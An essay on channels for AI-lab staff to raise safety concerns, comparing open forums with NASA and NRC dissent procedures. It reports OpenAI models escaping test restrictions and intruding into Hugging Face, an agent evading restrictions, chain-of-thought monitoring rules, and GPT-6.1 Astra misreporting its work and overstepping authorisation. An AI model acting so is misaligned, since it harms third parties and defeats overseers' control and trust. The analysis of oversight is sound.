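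A union could still give DeepMind's researchers somewhere to talk. To comply with new employment law, Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, contact its UK employees in person and online, according to ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees* reports that the agreement doesn't cover DeepMind, where a separate arrangement is likely. On a union's own channel, researchers could discuss a military contract without Google's moderators, but they couldn't safely describe a fault in an unreleased model because people outside the company might read it.

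## OpenAI in 2026: warnings sent privately to executives

At DeepMind, Alex Turner messaged his proposal to the chief executive. Two OpenAI employees also wrote directly to their leadership, emailing senior executives that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. Their worry was close to the one Ines has about her weekend test. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their restrictions during internal tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

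### A warning and an instruction to hurry

*The New York Times* reviewed the emails and published the story on 29 September. Sözcü's *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi* summarizes it. The employees were worried about the tests of how advanced and safe OpenAI's newest models are. Executives told them to finish these tests as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no safeguards after their warning. OpenAI replied that it takes concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

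The newspaper read the emails, so there is little reason to doubt that the employees gave the warning or that executives pressed for speed. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is less well supported, because it comes only from the two employees, whom Sözcü does not name. An executive could have asked the monitoring engineers about the problem without telling the two employees.

The executives may have had a reason to hurry besides the launch date. Until a company has tested a new model, it doesn't know what the model can do or which safeguards the model needs, so a slow test leaves a possibly dangerous model unexamined for longer. But not knowing what the model can do is also a reason to watch the test closely.

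OpenAI has since conceded much of the employees' point. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, it said it already had automatic monitors that read a model's chain of thought. It used them on many of its main training runs and most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the intrusion. The company believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion began on Saturday 11 July, so the alert would have gone out by Friday.

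In late May, a team at OpenAI saw signs that an agent was getting around its restrictions. About six weeks later, the leaders who handled a related security incident still didn't know what those signs meant. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a test.

OpenAI also requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its recent models. After the most severe alerts, the people on duty have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI can meet that limit on a Saturday night only if someone is reading the alerts then, which is what Ines wanted.

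These admissions support the two employees' general claim about monitoring, but they don't show that the emails were about the same tests or that the employees foresaw anything like the intrusion.

OpenAI's reply about internal channels doesn't explain what went wrong with the emails. The employees had already reached people more powerful than the Compliance team, but an email doesn't require anyone to open a case file. Under OpenAI's published policy, Compliance could also have taken the concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which supervises the executives who wanted the tests to move faster. Whether the two employees went to Compliance is not publicly known.

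### David Robinson on OpenAI's culture

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI soon after the story appeared, blamed the company's culture for its failures. He had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major launches, overseeing those for 12 frontier models, and had helped draft the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company judges whether a model is too risky to release. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", appeared in *The Atlantic* on 3 October.

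Robinson thinks people who have succeeded through extreme confidence lack the humility this work needs. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as writing that their approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". OpenAI releases a system, finds out what goes wrong and then strengthens the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argues that this makes regular failures inevitable and that they get bigger as models become more capable.

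"The time for trial and error is over," he writes, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, which plan slowly and have several layers of protection in case one fails. He also wants new research into how to make models behave safely when nobody is watching them.

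Robinson's explanation differs from Morrison and Milliken's theory of silence, in which managers dislike criticism and employees stop offering it. Overconfident executives may be happy to hear a warning but assume they can fix whatever happens. The reported answer to the two emails fits Robinson's explanation, although ordinary anxiety about a late launch would explain it equally well. If Robinson is right, OpenAI could make its employees feel entirely safe to speak and still ignore much of what they said.

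Robinson saw 12 launches up close, which gives his opinion weight, but his essay can't show why the executives answered two emails as they did. He acknowledges that he had hired a public relations firm, but says speaking out was his own decision. In September he had sounded less certain. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* quotes a social media post in which he said that things at OpenAI were changing significantly by the day, but "I do not know whether we are changing fast ..."

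Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for fundamental change, but that the company moved too fast for this to be realistic. He now expects stronger incentives for safety to come from outside the companies. Under the exit agreements that OpenAI abandoned in 2024, he could have lost his shares for publishing such an essay.

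OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can manage. A spokesperson added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." For example, the company had cancelled a release five days before the essay appeared.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at writing and finishing demanding tasks without human help. But it was worse in two ways, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

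GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also began tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services when this might have been unsafe. Jain said OpenAI faced a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from lazily giving up at obstacles. The new model was less lazy than the old one, but Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

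OpenAI's decision-makers seem to have learned of the concerns through the company's routine pre-release testing. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) attributes the concerns to researchers who found problems during internal tests. The results were worse than the previous model's and fell short of the company's standard, so OpenAI decided against the release. InfoCity, Rai and Reporter.gr mention no petition, companywide post or question at a meeting. They don't identify who made the final decision or say whether the researchers had to argue for it.

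These researchers had two advantages over the two employees who sent the emails. A release presumably needs someone's approval, so a bad result delays it until an executive is willing to overrule the testers, whereas the tests that worried the two employees would continue unless an executive stopped them. The researchers could also cite a comparison between two models. An employee who complains of too little monitoring has no such figure, and her manager can reply that nothing has gone wrong so far.

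Timing may also explain much of the difference in outcomes. When the two employees wrote their emails, the Hugging Face intrusion hadn't happened. By late September, OpenAI had disclosed several further incidents, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed a call from Anthropic's leaders to slow development, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. An executive who dismissed a warning before July might have acted on the same warning in September. Cancelling the launch was also less costly because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra. It released another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, Voice of Sikkim reports.

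The standard that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra is also a standard for products. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". The two employees were worried about what models might do before reaching users. The model at the centre of the July intrusion was for research only, so OpenAI had no release to cancel.

OpenAI still has GPT-6.1 Astra after cancelling its release. According to InfoCity, the company plans to study what caused the problems, train the model's base further, and build new GPT-6 models from it. The release standard won't apply until there is a new product to judge, so during that work the public depends on the monitoring that OpenAI made compulsory in August.

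### If the two employees had posted their warning

The two employees could probably have posted their warning on Slack, where much of the company would have seen it. This might have helped because several groups each knew part of the problem. They knew that some tests lacked monitoring. Other engineers ran OpenAI's existing monitors and might have known how quickly they could extend them. In late May, a third group saw an agent getting around its restrictions.

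If someone in that third group had remembered the post, they could have replied with what they had seen. Executives would then have had a report of an agent already breaking the rules, which is harder to put off addressing than a general complaint about oversight. The leaders who dealt with the security incident in July might also have found the thread by searching for similar cases.

A post would also have put more pressure on the executives. They could easily tell two people by email that the tests needed to move faster, but would have found it much more awkward to tell the whole research staff that a launch date mattered more than monitoring. OpenAI's employees had already made the company's president back down in another dispute.

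But the executives had already heard the warning and chosen to move quickly, so a post could have changed their minds only by putting pressure on them or giving them new facts. They also controlled the computing power and engineers' time needed to extend the monitors. Many colleagues wanted the launch to succeed too. If they shared the optimism that Robinson describes, a long discussion could have ended with most of them agreeing that OpenAI would deal with any problem when it came up. Others might have assumed that someone senior was already handling it.

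For security reasons, the two employees would also have had to avoid saying which tests they meant. The team that saw the agent in May would then have found it harder to see the connection.

Even if a post had persuaded the executives, it might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI's estimate of a day's warning applies to the monitors it uses now, and its investigators improved their monitoring methods with hindsight. The monitors available before July might have missed more. The people who received the alert would also have had to recognize how serious it was. In early July, OpenAI's leaders failed to recognize the seriousness of information that some of their staff already had.

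A Slack post would probably have had a better chance than the emails of getting monitors onto the tests, mostly because of what the other team saw in May. How much better depends on details OpenAI hasn't made public, such as when the employees wrote, which tests they named and whether anyone had already complained about the same gap on Slack. If people had discussed it there for weeks without result, another post would have added little.

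The most useful missing fact is what the team that saw the agent in May did next. If its members described what they saw in an open channel and nobody reacted, there is little reason to think the two employees would have gotten a better response there. If they told only their own manager, they could have learned from a thread about unmonitored tests who else needed to know.

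## Open forums and formal escalation compared on technical risk

A Slack post might have won the two OpenAI employees more support than their emails did, but support doesn't always lead to a decision. In January 2003, NASA engineers spent more than a week discussing possible damage to the space shuttle *Columbia*. Those closest to the problem wanted photographs of its wing but never got them. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

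### How the *Columbia* engineers failed to get a decision

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs the discussion from emails, logs and transcripts. About 82 seconds after liftoff on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. The head of the group that reviews launch film asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, about getting pictures of the wing in orbit. The military could take such pictures.

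Boeing analysts worked through the holiday weekend, although managers had decided there was no rush. They estimated the damage with a model called Crater, which engineers had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times that size, at roughly 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a gouge deeper than the heat shield's tiles, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath. The engineers discounted this result, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small debris. To be more certain, they needed to know exactly where the foam had hit.

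On 21 January a contractor's manager telephoned Lambert Austin, who was in charge of systems integration for the shuttle, to ask for pictures. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who helped lead the analysis, emailed the same request to his own engineering managers that day, asking, "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

The next morning Hale asked the military to start planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the flight, stopped it within 90 minutes. She had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and none knew of one. She didn't ask the engineers who were analysing the strike, and later said she hadn't known they wanted pictures. She also doubted that anything could be done about damage in orbit.

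The engineers then heard that they had to show a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked what this meant, most of the engineers shrugged. They had to show that the damage was bad before anyone would get them the pictures they needed to find out how bad it was.

Rocha drafted but never sent an email in which he called the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and mentioned the posters NASA used to tell staff to speak up if something wasn't safe. He told investigators that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command and that he had shown a printout to a colleague. A NASA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2003) that Rocha had given the printout to a supervisor and had not sent the email more widely because of its tone. Both accounts fit the unspoken rules against going over the boss's head and embarrassing him. The day after he wrote the draft, a colleague in mission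 operations offered to request the pictures through her own department. Rocha declined because he expected that the same managers would have to agree.

On 24 January so many engineers came to hear the results that some had to stand in the hallway. The analysis team said it had found no danger to the flight, but stressed that it didn't know where the foam had hit and that Crater wasn't designed for such a large piece. An hour later a manager summarized this for Ham's team without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but Ham mainly asked whether the damage would only mean repairs after landing. The minutes of the meeting left out the debris strike.

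The discussion broke down between those two meetings. The engineers had a doubt and knew how to settle it, but nobody with authority over the pictures was required to decide on their request and explain the decision. NASA's rules called for a "Tiger Team" in such cases, with defined duties and a responsible manager, but the analysis team never got that status. According to a later NASA presentation, the refusals set off "crazy rumors" and left the engineers unsure what to do after being turned down.

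More open discussion might not have saved the crew. On 27 January a manager asked several engineers, including Rocha, whether they agreed that the flight was safe. They all did, though most of their colleagues still wanted pictures. Their analysis was weakest on the panels along the wing's front edge, where the fatal hole was. If the engineers had voted, they would therefore probably have wrongly judged the shuttle safe, though they would have rightly chosen to take pictures. Even with pictures, a repair or rescue might have failed.

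Telling a responsible official wasn't enough either. NASA's highest-ranking safety official heard about the possible request and deferred to the shuttle managers. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, the head of human space flight also failed to take up the Defense Department's offer of spy satellite pictures.

### NASA's procedure for dissent

NASA now has a formal procedure for people whose objections have been rejected. *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a Formal Dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges not to be in NASA's best interests, and important enough for higher managers to review promptly. An earlier set of NASA slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, excludes preferences such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." The dissenter must have a sound argument and request the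 formal procedure.

A dissenter at NASA first raises the concern with her team leader or supervisor, or with the chair of the board making the decision. If they can't agree, both sides present their views together to the next level of management, according to slides attributed to NASA. Managers at least two levels above the original decision must also hear of the dispute. Officials called technical authorities, who are responsible for engineering, safety or health, guide the case through the process. Management gives the dissenter a documented decision, which goes into the project's record, according to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*. She can appeal one level at a time, up to the head of NASA.

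Under this procedure, Rocha could have gone over Ham's head without breaking the rules. Ham would have had to answer the engineers who wanted the pictures, and her superiors would have known about the dispute. But someone still has to start the procedure, and Rocha was reluctant even to send an email. NASA's *Dissenting Opinions* recommends that managers seek out dissent, because in past accidents technically sound objections never reached decision-makers.

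In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees wrote to the agency's interim administrator to oppose "rapid and wasteful changes" ordered by the White House, Flying (2025) reports. They also described a "culture of fear" that silenced staff. The administration defended its priorities and dismissed the objections. Formal escalation seems better suited to a dispute over a single engineering decision, because no one at NASA can overrule the White House.

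### The nuclear regulator's procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, gives its staff two formal ways to disagree. They can use the non-concurrence process while a position is still in draft. Once the agency has settled on a position, they can file a differing professional opinion under a directive (NRC, 2023).

The employee normally talks to her managers first. If that fails, she files a form with the programme manager. In it she identifies the position she disputes, explains why she disagrees and what might happen if the agency keeps that position, and proposes an alternative. She also rates how urgent, complex and important for safety the issue is, and can suggest experts to judge it. The programme manager screens the form and may bring the two sides together to try to settle the dispute quickly.

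If the case goes ahead, it gets a number and appears as pending on an internal website. A panel of NRC experts independent of the dispute reviews the case and writes a report. A senior manager, such as the director of the relevant office, then gives the employee a decision with reasons and sets dates for any follow-up work. Contractors can file cases, but only employees can appeal. Appeals go to the agency's executive director for operations, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them.

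The NRC keeps the whole case file, and the employee can ask the agency to make it public. The programme doesn't accept fully anonymous filings, but a manager can file on behalf of an employee who wants to keep her name confidential. The employee must follow the final decision in her work even if she still disagrees with it.

In 2023 the NRC aimed to decide an employee's formal objection within 135 business days and any appeal within another 77, or about ten months in all. That is too slow for some disputes. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes one at the Palo Verde nuclear plant, where an explosion disabled one of a reactor's two emergency generators. The plant's licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with one generator disabled, but the NRC extended this to up to 62 days, and one or more NRC employees filed formal objections. Under the 2023 goal, a decision could have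 taken 27 weeks, long after the 62 days were over.

In March 2026, the NRC shortened its goal for handling differing views to between 11 and 21 business days. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency now ranks cases by safety importance and frees the people handling them from other work. Two trials of the new approach, both on drafts, averaged 7.5 business days. Mike King, the executive director for operations, said earlier cases had been slow although many weren't very significant for safety. Congress had asked that any delays be proportionate to the risk, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes nuclear energy, wanted the NRC to hear differing views without using "disproportionate resources".

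Quicker answers help anyone who objects to something already under way. Ranking cases by seriousness is riskier, because the employee and the agency may disagree about how serious the issue is. A hurried screener could make the same mistake as the agency and rank a serious case low.

### How often staff use these procedures

NRC employees use the two processes about ten times a year or less, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. This may be because informal discussion settles nearly everything else, or because people are afraid to file. In 2018 the NRC studied reprisal and its chilling effect on staff who raise concerns, and it revised the directive partly in response. Managers may not lower a performance rating because someone filed, and the inspector general can investigate retaliation. The directive also says that colleagues must not marginalize the person who filed, but this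 is much harder to enforce, and being shunned is one of the things that employees who stay silent fear most.

*Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group POGO, compared dissent channels in US agencies and found few public success stories. Some channels only make leaders aware of a dissent, while others, mostly in technical agencies, lead to an investigation and a conclusion. Agencies also differ on whether an employee can appeal.

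Some successes may never become public. When NRC staff asked the commissioners to approve changes to reactor inspections, for example, they attached a colleague's non-concurrence and the response to it, but kept both out of the public version. The commissioners could read the objection before they decided, but outsiders can't tell whether it changed anything.

### Why votes can hide a serious flaw

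An open forum is more visible than any of these procedures, but its voting system can rank a specialist's concern below more popular questions. Suppose 2,000 employees vote on questions for an all-hands meeting, and 600 of them support a question about pay. Only 40 employees understand a flaw in how the company tests its models. Even if all 40 voted for a question about the flaw, it would need 561 more votes from people who don't understand the flaw to rank first.

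The result correctly shows that more people are worried about pay, but votes don't measure how serious a problem is. Suppose the pay problem costs employees $2 million a year, and the flaw has a one in ten chance of causing $100 million of damage. The expected loss from the flaw is $10 million, five times the annual cost of the pay problem, but the flaw gets one-thirtieth of the votes.

The company could also show what share of the relevant specialists support each question. Half of them support the question about testing, which ought to get an executive's attention. However, someone would have to decide who counts as a specialist, and a manager could leave out his critics.

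Votes can also cause herding, where people copy earlier opinions instead of judging for themselves. If the first three people to reply call the flaw harmless, readers who know less about testing may go along with them. Hiding votes and replies for a day would reduce this, but it would also delay useful corrections.

Managers who rely on experts can still make mistakes. Ham and other shuttle managers trusted an engineer who knew the tiles well and thought the foam had done no serious harm. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that he wasn't an expert on the panels at the front of the wing, and that nobody questioned how far his expertise went. A wider discussion might have exposed this mistake.

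### The two routes side by side

The table compares a post on a typical company forum with a case under the NRC's procedure for established positions.

| | Open forum | NRC procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the concern | Anyone who happens to read the thread | The panel, the managers involved and others who need to know, while other staff see its subject |
| Who must answer | Nobody | A senior manager, who must give reasons |
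| Deadline | None | A goal of 11 to 21 business days |
| Record | A thread, which someone may delete | A case file with the panel's report and the decision |
| Protection of the speaker | Whatever the law and company policy provide | A written ban on reprisal, including in performance reviews |
| Confidentiality | Usually none, since people post under their own names | A manager can file for the employee, but a public records request may expose her |
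| Exposure to error | Many readers can correct a mistake, but rumours spread too | Experts check the claim, but may share a blind spot |
| Exposure to herding | High if votes and early replies are visible | Lower, though panel members may defer to the most senior one |

A forum is better than the formal procedure for finding a missing fact, but worse for getting a decision. The *Columbia* engineers had already found each other, so a manager who had to answer would have helped them more than additional readers. Ines, who thinks this weekend's test has too little monitoring, needs a forum to find out whether there is a second monitor and, if there isn't, a formal procedure to get the plan changed before Friday. Even a procedure that met the NRC's new goal would take too long for her.

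### Turning a post into a tracked issue

A company could let any employee turn a forum post into a tracked issue. Suppose Ines posts her question on Wednesday and makes it a tracked issue. The software assigns it to the manager in charge of the test, who has until Thursday evening to change the plan, keep it and explain why, or ask for more time, in which case the test waits. His answer appears under her post, with any sensitive details in a restricted file. Votes make no difference, so 20 worried specialists get the same treatment as 600 people asking about pay. Assigning the issue to one person also counters the bystander effect.

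AI companies already have parts of this system. OpenAI, through its Compliance team, and Microsoft, through its reporting portal, follow up on concerns about safety or misuse, but colleagues can't see the follow-up and neither company publishes a deadline for it. Anthropic's notebooks are open to colleagues, but apparently nobody has to answer a doubt posted there.

One objection is that this adds procedure but no power, because a manager could write "noted" and carry on. The *Columbia* case strongly supports this objection. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the fuel tank hit another shuttle's booster during launch. NASA had classed the earlier foam losses it knew about as anomalies, which someone had to fix or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time managers instead gave the tank's engineers an "action" to find the cause. The action had an owner and a due date of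 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to fly on 10 November. NASA later postponed the due date until after *Columbia*'s planned return, so two shuttles, the second of them *Columbia*, flew while the issue was open.

A tracked issue will do little unless an answer is due before the test and a late answer delays the test. The owner may still close the issue on weak grounds. After a foam loss in 1983, NASA closed the anomaly once workers had repaired the shuttle, and its paperwork for the next flight didn't mention correcting the cause. So Ines should be able to appeal to someone who isn't responsible for keeping the test on schedule.

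### Putting doubts in front of the decision-maker

The NRC's practice of attaching an objection to the paper it concerns could also work at an AI company. Before an executive approved a test, she would receive any doubts still unresolved on the forum, in the words of the people who raised them, and would have to write and sign a reply to each. Under this rule at NASA, Ham would have read the engineers' own warning that they were using Crater far outside its tested range, instead of hearing a colleague's short summary.

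She could still approve the test, so this gives employees no veto. But she could not truthfully say later that nobody told her, and her superiors could see which doubts she overruled if they looked. A company could also add those doubts to the quarterly disclosures its directors already receive under California law. That could prevent a later bad decision, but it would come too late for a test that weekend.

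A company could also let someone file on an employee's behalf, as the NRC does. A trusted person outside Ines's team would post her doubt and pass on the questions and replies. This would give her no power over the test, but it might persuade a frightened employee to speak at all. Only 40 people understand the subject, so colleagues might still guess who she was.

### A limited power to pause

Reviewers would have more power if they could briefly pause the work, as Alex Turner proposed for Google's military contracts. An AI company could let them delay an internal test for 48 hours. The pause would do almost nothing to stop a decision like the Pentagon agreement, which Google's leaders had considered for months, because executives determined to go ahead could wait. It would help Ines more, because two days may be long enough to find someone to read the alerts on Saturday.

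Pauses delay testing, and some would turn out to be unnecessary. If a company ran 100 such tests a year and reviewers held ten of them for two days each, it would lose 20 days of testing. Its executives would probably press the reviewers to hold fewer tests, so the reviewers shouldn't report to anyone whose launch depends on them.

OpenAI already accepts this kind of interruption from software. It expects staff to pause an activity if they can't quickly show that a severe monitoring alert was false. An engineer's doubt would need more screening than an alert, since anyone can raise a doubt at any time. But monitors can't flag problems in tests they don't cover, so the company would have to rely on someone like Ines to notice those.
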